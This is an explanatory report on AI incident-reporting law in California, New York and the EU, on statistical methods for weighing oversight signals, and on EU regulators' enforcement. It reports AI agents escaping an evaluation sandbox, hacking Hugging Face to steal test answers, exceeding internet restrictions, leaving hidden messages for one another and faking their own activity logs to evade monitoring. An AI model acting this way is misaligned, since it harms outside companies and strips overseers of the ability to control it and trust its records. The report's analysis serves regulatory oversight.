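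OpenAI told the Commission and the public by 21 July, soon after it identified its agents. If every deadline in the table of rules had applied and had started on 20 July, New York's would have expired on 23 July, the EU's five-day limit on 25 July and California's on 4 August. It is unclear whether any of those deadlines legally applied.

### Was it a critical safety incident?

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in essentially the same way. The definition has four categories, and an event has to fit only one of them. Three of the four require somebody to have suffered harm:

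- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws reserve the word "catastrophic" for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so none of these apply. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but under these laws a loss of control counts only if someone is injured.

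The remaining category covers deception and requires no injury. Its wording has several parts, and an incident must satisfy all of them.

To fit the statute's wording, a model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". Arnold and Llerena were unsure in July whether this had happened, because an agent that uses every available means to finish a task is not necessarily deceiving anyone. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, has since reported that the investigators found agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers use such logs to monitor agents, so faking them fits the wording well. Küsters reports that concealment was not the main problem, since some agents' working text appeared to acknowledge that what they were doing was illegitimate. I don't think the two findings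 are contradictory, because a model can be candid in one record and falsify another.

The deception must also happen "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception. Mission Local shortens the condition to incidents "outside of an evaluation", which would exclude the breach. ExploitGym is meant to elicit hacking skill in a closed environment, not attempts to mislead OpenAI or attack a real company, so the breach probably meets the actual condition.

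Finally, the deception must occur in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest part to satisfy. The financial damage was limited, and many further events would have to occur before a break-in at a software company led to 50 deaths. The best reply is that the statute's test is risk, not damage already done. Hundreds of agents worked together to leave a sandbox and attack a company unconnected to their test, which is evidence of what similar agents might do to a hospital or a power grid. But almost any gain in hacking ability raises that risk a little, and it is hard to say how large an increase must be to count as "material".

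California officials decided the breach was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Snow's conclusion is defensible because of the requirement about catastrophic risk, but he spoke 16 days before the investigators published their evidence about the faked logs. California lacked the facts that a good report would have contained when it had to decide whether OpenAI owed it one. Arnold and Llerena criticise the definition because a developer or official may need a full investigation to tell whether an incident involved deception or increased a catastrophic risk.

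California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the breach. OpenAI has asked the state to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Governor Gavin Newsom has asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

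### Did EU law require a report?

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but this does not establish that it had to. A company may report an incident as a precaution, and the Commission has said that doing so is not an admission of wrongdoing. Whether the duty applied depends on whether the AI Act covered the model during the test and whether the breach was a "serious incident".

The first condition is hard to meet because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development carried out before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Küsters concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because the model was unreleased, the evaluation was internal, and the duties in Article 55 apply to providers of models already on the market. He considers the gap structural, since developers run their most demanding tests before release.

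*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues instead that the breach in this case was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies against assuming that the Act does not cover a model they keep in-house.

There are several ways to argue that Article 2(8) did not protect OpenAI:

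- The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the agents ended up attacking a real company. The difficulty is that OpenAI had planned a closed test.
- The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. If so, the model was already on the market in the legal sense when it escaped.
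- Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, has said that the Act can apply from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*.
- Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market, it would be harder to describe the whole episode as pre-market testing.

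Regnier's argument would give Europeans the most protection, but it has the least support in the text. Whether Article 2(8) applies depends on what the developer was doing and whether the model had reached the market, not on where the damage occurred. His approach would also make the duty to report depend on luck. If two agents escaped from the same test, and one attacked a French company while the other attacked a Brazilian one, the developer might have to report only the first. The developer might not have to report an agent that almost escaped, because it would have had no effect on the market.

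Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, are also dissatisfied and have said that the law does not cover research or testing. Sergey Lagodinsky, who also helped negotiate it, told MLex that a promise to assess incidents case by case "is not enough for legal certainty".

The second condition, that the breach was a serious incident, is also open to dispute. Fischer and Presta note that the Act's definition refers to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Stealing test answers does not clearly fit any of these. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, which would cover the Hugging Face breach, but the guidelines are not binding.

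OpenAI had agreed to the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches, so it had good reason to report even if the Act did not require it to. A developer that wanted to keep a similar breach quiet could reasonably argue that it had no duty to report it to the AI Office. Only a court can settle that argument, although the Commission could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its interpretation.

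### The posts on DseWiki

It is harder to tell whether the reporting rules cover the roughly 18,000 posts that OpenAI's agents left on the German wiki. The agents had bypassed restrictions on their internet access, but TNW points out that neither of the Code's deadlines obviously applies, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable damage. OpenAI has not said whether the agents used a released model, so Article 2(8) might also exempt the episode.

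The American definition does not fit the incident any better. The posts injured nobody, and anyone could read them. The agents' attempts to evade OpenAI's restrictions might count as subverting its controls, but it would be difficult to argue that agents exchanging answers about tobacco statistics demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident.

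News organisations disagree about whether OpenAI filed a report on the wiki. On 7 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had filed one, in a story that CNA carried as *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. On 18 September, Euractiv said in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki posts.

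Both accounts draw on statements from Regnier. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) quotes him at greater length, in Spanish. He said that the Commission was fully aware of "the incident" and confirmed that it had received "an incident report" from OpenAI and was examining it. OpenAI probably did file something about the wiki, since the questions to Regnier were about the wiki. But he did not say so explicitly in that quotation, and he may have meant OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, which the Commission already had. An overseer should not rely on the wiki report's existence until the Commission or OpenAI clears up the contradiction.

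Regnier also declined to say when the report had arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI filed it on time. The wiki's server logs show visits from OpenAI's addresses beginning on 21 June. If those visitors understood what they were reading, and if the five-day limit applied, OpenAI should have reported by 26 June. The Commission confirmed on 7 September, 78 days after the first visit, that it had a report, which OpenAI may have filed at any time before then.

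### The developer has to notice and classify the event

All these rules depend on the developer to start the process. It has to notice an event, decide that the event meets the legal definition, and then file a report. The chance that an authority hears about an event is therefore

P(report) = P(notice) × P(classify as reportable | notice) × P(file | classify as reportable)

Suppose a developer notices half of its incidents, considers a third of those reportable, and always files when it thinks it should. The authority receives a report on one incident in six, even though the developer never knowingly broke the law. Nobody has measured these probabilities, but the cases of 2026 show how each step can fail.

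Misbehaviour is hard to notice when developers run agents at scale. Küsters explains that a warning sign may be easy to recognise in one agent's working text and still be useless as an alarm across millions of runs. If 1,000 of ten million runs involved serious misbehaviour, a monitor that caught 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the good ones would produce 900 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Staff would have to investigate about 12 alarms to find each real case. They might reasonably raise the threshold to make the work manageable, and miss more incidents as a result.

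OpenAI's monitoring missed the message board inside its own systems, and Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did. But some OpenAI staff had probably seen the wiki posts in June. The delay in that case probably occurred because OpenAI considered the episode similar to misalignment it had already described in public.

Classification also mattered in other cases from 2026. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI made no formal report to the AI Office, according to Euractiv, which infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. If OpenAI's description is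 accurate, it may have had nothing to report, but the AI Office could not determine that from the absence of a report.

A developer may also notice an event but report it late. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI has apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

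Narrow definitions also affect how hard a company looks for incidents. A developer that investigates a strange log entry may discover an incident that it has to report, and it can avoid that duty by not investigating. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar problem with duties that begin only when a company carries out a risk assessment, since the company could avoid them by assessing less. Most developers have strong reasons of their own to find dangerous faults, but a law should not give them a reason to avoid looking.

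GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government testers and the developers' own announcements. Mandatory reports have so far added little to what outsiders know, partly because they are confidential and partly because, according to Fischer and Presta, no break-out has clearly met the American definition.

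California will soon publish some information about the reports it receives. From 1 January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must send the state legislature an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the first report lists no incidents, that would not show that 2026 was a safe year, because the office has already decided that the break-in at Hugging Face does not count as a critical safety incident.

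## Weighing signals and deciding when to act

A run of complaints, one bad test result or an empty official report can each come from a safe model or a dangerous one. An overseer has to combine these signals, estimate how likely a serious defect is, and decide whether that probability justifies acting.

### Combining two weak signals

Suppose that one in every hundred models like the hospital's agent has a serious defect. This figure and the others in this example are invented, to illustrate the method. A defective model sets off a burst of complaints 80% of the time. A sound model does so 10% of the time, perhaps because users have misunderstood a feature. An independent test then flags 70% of defective models and 5% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 such models, the overseer should expect roughly these numbers:

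| | Defective | Sound | Chance that a model in this row is defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Models with a burst of complaints | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| Models with a burst that also fail the test | 56 | 50 | 53% |

The complaints alone leave the overseer more than 90% confident that the model is sound, because sound models are so much more common. Bayes' rule gives the same answers. The odds that the model is unsound start at 1 to 99. The complaints multiply them by 8 (80% divided by 10%), and the test multiplies them by 14 (70% divided by 5%), which gives odds of about 1.13 to 1, or a probability of 53%.

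The answer depends heavily on how often sound models attract complaints. If they did so 30% of the time, the complaints would raise the 1% to only 2.6%, and the test would then raise it to 27%. Nobody has published such a rate for AI models. An overseer could roughly estimate it by counting how many past launches drew a burst of complaints that turned out to be unfounded.

Multiplying by 14 also assumes that the test and the complaints would not be wrong for the same reason. If the complaints came from customers of a reseller that had altered the model, and the tester bought access from the same reseller, the test would mostly repeat the error in the complaints.

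### Reports that copy other reports

Suppose a newspaper now runs a story based entirely on the original complaints. It would have been about as likely to run the story if the model were sound, so the estimate stays at 53%. If the reporter did a little checking, so that the story was 95% likely with a defect and 90% likely without one, the estimate would rise to 54%. An overseer who mistook the story for a second, independent set of complaints would multiply the odds by 8 again and get 90%.

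AI overseers, like drug regulators, can receive more than one report of the same event. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that its adverse event database contains duplicates in which a consumer and the drug's sponsor both reported one event. An overseer should trace every report to the person who saw the failure and count those people instead of the reports.

### When nobody complains

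Under the same invented figures, 20% of defective released models and 90% of sound ones draw no burst of complaints. The absence of a burst therefore multiplies the odds of a defect by 0.2/0.9, which lowers the chance of one from 1% to about 0.2%. This is useful reassurance if enough people have used the model for long enough to run into a fault.

If only the developer's staff use a model, there will be no public complaints whether or not it has a defect. Their absence is therefore not evidence, and a 1% estimate of the probability of a defect stays at 1%, even after a year. Selling the model to a few customers under confidentiality agreements makes the absence of complaints only slightly more informative. If a defective model would produce public complaints 5% of the time and a sound model 1% of the time, seeing none lowers the estimate only to 0.96%.

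How much a lack of complaints reveals also depends on the kind of defect. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the sycophantic GPT-4o update was unusually easy to turn into a popular post, while many serious flaws are less "clickworthy". They compare it with Reddit accounts of people who developed "spiritual delusions" while using ChatGPT. Those problems seemed to develop over weeks of conversation, which no single screenshot could convey. If nobody complains about a chatbot's flattery, it probably isn't flattering people much. A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence that it isn't causing slow psychological harm, so an overseer should do this calculation separately for each type of defect.

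### Estimating the incidents on neither list

Two incomplete lists of incidents can give an estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose one list has 120 incidents, another has 80, and 24 appear on both. The second list caught 24 of the first list's 120, or one in five. If it catches one in five of all incidents, its 80 entries imply a total of 400:

total = (120 × 80) / 24 = 400

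Together the lists contain 176 different incidents, so about 224 are on neither. Ecologists developed this method, capture-recapture, to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count cases of disease. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a version with a small correction, which would give a total of 391 here. Allowing only for chance, the 95% interval would be roughly 280 to 500.

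That study lists four conditions for an adequate estimate. The population must be clearly defined and closed, researchers must be able to match cases across the lists, neither list may rely on the other, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. All four are hard to meet for AI incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor define an incident slightly differently. Matching is also error-prone when one database gives the wrong year, as the OECD's did for DseWiki. If researchers failed to recognise half of the 24 shared incidents, their estimate would double to 800.

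The most serious problem is that both databases depend on news coverage, which pushes the estimate down. Suppose 1,000 incidents happened and the press covered 400. One list picks up 30% of the covered incidents and the other independently picks up 20%. The lists then have 120 and 80 entries with 24 in common, as before, and the formula again gives 400, which is the number of incidents that made the news. The other 600 could not appear on either list, so they don't affect the result.

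The estimate would probably be even lower in practice, because widely covered incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, whether people submit the news stories or software collects them. If the overlap were 48 instead of 24, the formula would give 200. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A second database with the same bias would do little to correct it.

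*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian comparison of registers of workplace deaths, cautions that researchers cannot directly test whether two lists are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists. For AI, the third list should come from a source other than the news, such as insurance claims or complaints sent directly to a regulator.

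*A pragmatic classification framework* treats the databases' counts as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, even when they count some events twice. This is fair for estimating a total but not a trend, because the share of incidents that get reported can change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an AI incident index for insurers, describes how public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, while reporters lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. That loss of interest could make the count fall even as incidents became more common.

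### What drug-safety monitoring offers

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. In spontaneous reporting, patients, doctors and manufacturers tell the regulator when they suspect that a drug has caused harm. In March 2026, the FDA began moving its separate databases for drugs, vaccines and other products into one system, AEMS. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers and users would report harmful events after a model's release.

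The FDA does not require a reporter to prove that the drug caused the event, and it says nobody can use the reports to calculate how often a reaction occurs. The reports do not include the number of people who took the drug without an adverse event. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on a veterinary painkiller, illustrates this with two human painkillers. Paracetamol had 727 reports in 2024 and meloxicam had 10, but far more people take paracetamol.

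Drug-safety researchers partly get round this by comparing the mix of complaints. If a is the number of reports of one reaction to a drug, b the number of other reports about that drug, and c and d the same two numbers for comparison drugs, the proportional reporting ratio is

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30 of the 200 complaints about the hospital's agent concern deleted files, compared with 50 of 1,000 complaints about rival agents. The shares are 15% and 5%, so the ratio is 3. *Comparative analysis of adverse drug reaction reports for leukotriene receptor antagonists*, a study of asthma and allergy drugs, required at least three reports, a ratio above 2 and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1, along with similar results on a second measure. The complaints about deleted files would meet these criteria.

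That would justify a closer look but not a conclusion that the agent is more dangerous. If the agent's customers also sent in 400 complaints about billing, the ratio would fall even though the agent was deleting just as many files. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* adds that media attention and official warnings prompt people to report. A newspaper story about deleted records could therefore raise the ratio by itself.

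Researchers have also measured how many drug reactions go unreported, by looking intensively for reactions in a group of patients and checking how many had been reported to the regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) combined 37 such studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Doctors do not reliably report even grave cases. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites 674 Canadian cases of a life-threatening skin reaction, of which 4% were reported to the national programme.

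Multiplying the number of reports to correct for underreporting gives an unreliable estimate. If 94% of reactions went unreported, six reports would imply 100 reactions. But the middle half of the studies found underreporting rates from 82% to 98%, so the six reports could easily represent anywhere from 33 to 300 reactions. An AI regulator should measure its own rate. It could ask twenty hospitals to examine every file their agents deleted in one month, then calculate what share of the wrongful deletions had been reported.

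Reports are also more useful when someone analyses them together. Dai and colleagues contrast the American vaccine database, which officials monitor for unusual patterns, with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint system, which passes each complaint to the bank concerned. They know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the complaint data, although academics have found worrying trends in it. The complaint channels planned in New York and the EU could follow either model.

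*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) turns this kind of monitoring into a test that an overseer can run as each report arrives. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people exposed, and raises an alarm when the first is too large for chance to explain. The researchers tried it on past reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With the alarm set at twice the expected share, a quick version of the test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 22 February 2021, after 34 reports. A version with a stricter guarantee against false alarms needed 69 reports, which took about five weeks longer. A real overseer would probably have been slower, because the researchers already knew which illness to look for.

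The test depends on an assumption about how readily different customers report harm. Suppose hospitals are 4% of an agent's customers but send 14% of the complaints, 3.5 times their share of customers. If hospitals are at most twice as likely as the average customer to report a harm when it occurs, they suffer it at least 1.75 times as often as the average customer.

### Where models differ from medicines

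This calculation only works if the overseer knows that hospitals are 4% of customers. Health authorities count vaccinations by age and sex, but AI developers rarely publish comparable figures.

A developer can also change a model overnight, whereas a drug stays the same from month to month, so fifty complaints about one agent may include ten about an old version and forty about a new one.

AI use also has no standard unit comparable to a drug's dose. One customer may ask a model to correct a sentence, while another lets it work on a database for ten hours. Counting each of them as one user would make the model's work as an agent look safe in a month when most people used it for spelling. Failures per task or per hour of work would be a fairer measure, but only the developer and its customers have the data to calculate it.

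Misuse has no close counterpart in drug reporting, where a patient who develops a rash has a reason to report it because they want it to stop. A criminal who has persuaded a model to write malware knows the most about the failure but is the least likely to report it, because they want it to continue.

An overseer can often reproduce an AI failure by sending the model the same request again. This is an advantage over drug safety, where doctors can seldom give a patient the same drug again to see whether it causes the same injury.

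### Waiting for complaints or going on patrol

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress supervises government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and steps in when they do.

They argued that Congress has good reason to prefer alarms. Patrols spend time on work that has harmed nobody and can still miss violations outside the sample. With alarms, the people who were harmed do much of the monitoring. The argument is clearly strong for AI, since a product with hundreds of millions of users has far more observers than any government institute could employ.

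An alarm is raised only if someone notices the failure, realises that an AI system caused it, and knows whom to tell. The DseWiki moderator did only the first of these. Some people also have a motive to raise false alarms, such as a competitor who wants an investigation to delay a rival's launch. Once the regulator responds, it has to judge the explanation of a company that knows far more than it does. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes scholars who think that expert bureaucrats will use this kind of advantage to mislead legislators, and others who think that oversight can contain the problem. An AI developer has at least as large an advantage over most regulators.

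Patrols are most valuable where alarms are weak, as with harms that develop slowly, confidential business uses and models that few people can access. They also show how well the alarms are working. If random checks keep finding faults that nobody reported, the regulator knows that a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. However, each regulator may leave the patrolling to others, since the EU, for example, would benefit from a test that California paid for.

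A sensible regulator would use complaints to decide most of what it tests and keep a fixed share of its testing, perhaps a fifth, for models and customers chosen at random. That fraction is a guess, and the regulator should raise it if the random checks find many problems.

### When to escalate

Let p be the chance that a defect is real, C the cost of acting if the model turns out to be sound, and L the net loss that acting would prevent if the defect is real. The overseer should act when the expected loss from waiting is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

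pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

Different actions have different thresholds, as these invented figures for the hospital's agent illustrate:

| Action | Cost if the model is sound (C) | Loss prevented if it is defective (L) | Act when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission an independent test | €50,000 | €1 million | 4.8% |
| Demand documents from the developer | €250,000 | €1 million | 20% |
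| Suspend sales | €20 million | €10 million | 67% |

At the starting estimate of 1%, the overseer should do none of these things. The complaints raise the estimate to 7.5%, which justifies the test. The failed test raises it to 53%, which justifies a demand for documents but not a suspension.

A second test, on different tasks and with the same error rates, would settle whether to suspend sales. Another failure would raise the estimate to 94%, well above the threshold, and a pass would lower it to 26%. Waiting a week for the result makes sense if a real defect would do €1 million of damage in that time. If it could do €50 million of damage, the overseer should suspend sales at once and lift the suspension if the model passes.

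The weak point of this rule is L, the possible loss. Someone who sets it at €100 billion can justify suspending any model because of a rumour, and a developer's lobbyist can argue for a C almost as large. The overseer should publish both figures and the reasons for them before it knows which company the next complaint will concern.

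## How regulators have acted on signals

Regulators rarely publish the probabilities and consequences they weighed when deciding to act, so outsiders have to judge their decisions by what they did, how soon, and under which law. The European Commission's AI Office has the broadest powers over frontier models, but it could not enforce the AI Act against their developers until August 2026. By then, data protection, media and consumer authorities had been acting against AI products for three years, using laws that say little or nothing about AI.

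### How a signal reaches the AI Office

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes three reporting channels that the Office opened around the start of enforcement. Article 90 of the AI Act adds a fourth, for the Commission's scientific advisers.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | AI systems under the Office's authority, but not model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |
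| Whistleblower tool | Engineers, contractors and others who work with a provider | General-purpose models, and AI systems under the Office's authority | Yes |
| Downstream complaint (Article 89) | Companies that build an AI system on someone else's model | Model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel | A concrete risk at EU level, or a model that should be classed as having systemic risk | No |

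The public cannot use the complaints tool to report breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties that matter most for frontier AI, including risk assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. If the hospital bought its file-deleting agent from the company that trained the underlying model, the AI Office could take its complaint about the agent because, according to Mondaq, the Office supervises such systems. If a separate software firm built the agent on another company's model, the complaint would normally go to a national authority. Only the software firm could then make a formal complaint to the Office about the model, and it might hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on.

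A downstream complaint must set out a reasoned case, with evidence where possible. It can give the Office grounds to start asking questions, but it does not establish that anyone broke the law. The whistleblower tool lets the Office ask a source follow-up questions without learning who they are, which is useful because an anonymous tip is often too vague to act on at first.

The European Commission appoints the scientific panel's 60 independent experts for renewable two-year terms. The panel can ask the Commission to request documents it needs from a developer. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control and becoming harder to monitor. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents 85 days earlier, so on that subject the panel was helping the Office interpret a known problem.

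### From informal contact to a fine

The Office usually starts by talking to a company. In the year before enforcement, it held informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, found the Office's approach very cooperative in that period. Developers could decline to help, however. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office could not compel answers until 2 August 2026.

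Article 91 of the EU AI Act provides the power to request information. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information the AI Office requires, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It may conduct an evaluation if a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. An alert could therefore lead directly to an evaluation, without the Office first finding the developer's documents inadequate.

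Article 93 allows the Commission to require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. The Office therefore needs either its own testing expertise or experts it can hire quickly.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of reported third-quarter revenue alone would be about $509 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, misleading the Office or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own".

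The Office has few people for this work. Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in 2026. A report by the non-profit Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. The gap is large, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs.

### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be wrong, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

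One set of requests concerned safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the questions to the scientific panel in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office asked, among other things, whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Office also asked how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor a model after release. The other set of requests concerned how companies comply with EU copyright rules and what content they used for training.

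The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, but Virkkunen later confirmed in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. She said about ten companies had received the security questions and about 20 the copyright questions. Mondaq reports that more than 30 received the copyright questions, but Borak gives "more than 30" as the total for all the requests. Virkkunen's figures fit Borak's account better, so Mondaq probably mistook the overall total for the number of copyright requests.

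The copyright requests are unusual because no incident prompted them. The Office wrote to companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not joined the informal talks. A missing summary is much stronger evidence than a missing complaint usually is, because the law requires the company to publish the summary and anyone can check its website. It still doesn't prove a breach, because the Act gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before 2 August 2025. A company may also not have realised that its model counts as general-purpose. Asking for an explanation was therefore a sensible first step.

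The Office chose the recipients of the security questions differently. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that the Commission did not write to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some. OpenAI and Anthropic still received the questions, although they had briefed the Commission about their agents' break-ins by 31 July, according to The Financial Express, and had voluntarily handed over documents. Constantin cites a Euronews report that the Office judged those documents insufficient.

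On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions, this time about the incidents. Explaining the questions to reporters in Lisbon, Virkkunen said that companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If she is right, an honest reply to the Office could still omit incidents.

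Uuk notes that the Office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. One such report came from OpenAI, which acknowledged in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). The system card may have helped prompt the question, although the Commission has not said so.

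Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The article relies on unnamed sources, and a Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg also dates the questions about incidents to October. Virkkunen's more specific date is probably more accurate, unless the Office had made an earlier approach.

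The companies could rely on the AI Act's exemption for research and testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest the reply that the break-ins showed a failure to assess risk during internal research, regardless of where the damage occurred. This argument could be easier to defend for a model already on sale, because its provider has a continuing duty to assess its risks. The Commission could then use the escape as evidence of a poor assessment without showing that the Act covered the test itself. For a model that has never been on the market, the exemption would remain a serious obstacle.

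### Italy and ChatGPT

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, acted against ChatGPT more than three years before the AI Office had enforcement powers. On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed some subscribers' payment details. Users noticed the titles, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline that day to fix the bug.

Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It used a power under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, that lets an authority impose a temporary ban before it finishes investigating. The Garante cited the leak, but it also objected that OpenAI had not shown a legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. Anyone could have raised those two objections when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, but the leak made them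 urgent.

OpenAI responded to the Garante's order by blocking access from Italy. The Garante then published a list of conditions, and the service returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order, with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. OpenAI had made its changes long before either decision.

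### Italy and DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, acted against DeepSeek before any known leak. DeepSeek had released its R1 model on 20 January, and its chatbot app quickly became popular. DeepSeek's privacy policy stated that the company stored users' data in China. Euroconsumers, a group of European consumer organisations, complained to the Garante, which sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

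*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, says that Italy banned the DeepSeek app within 72 hours. That is accurate counting from the Garante's questions, but the ban came ten days after R1's release. CEPS also points out that the ban did not cover the model's weights, which anyone could still download. Someone in Milan who lost the app could run the same model on a rented computer. This was a reasonable result for privacy, since a copy running elsewhere does not send conversations to DeepSeek, but the same ban would have done almost nothing about dangerous capabilities.

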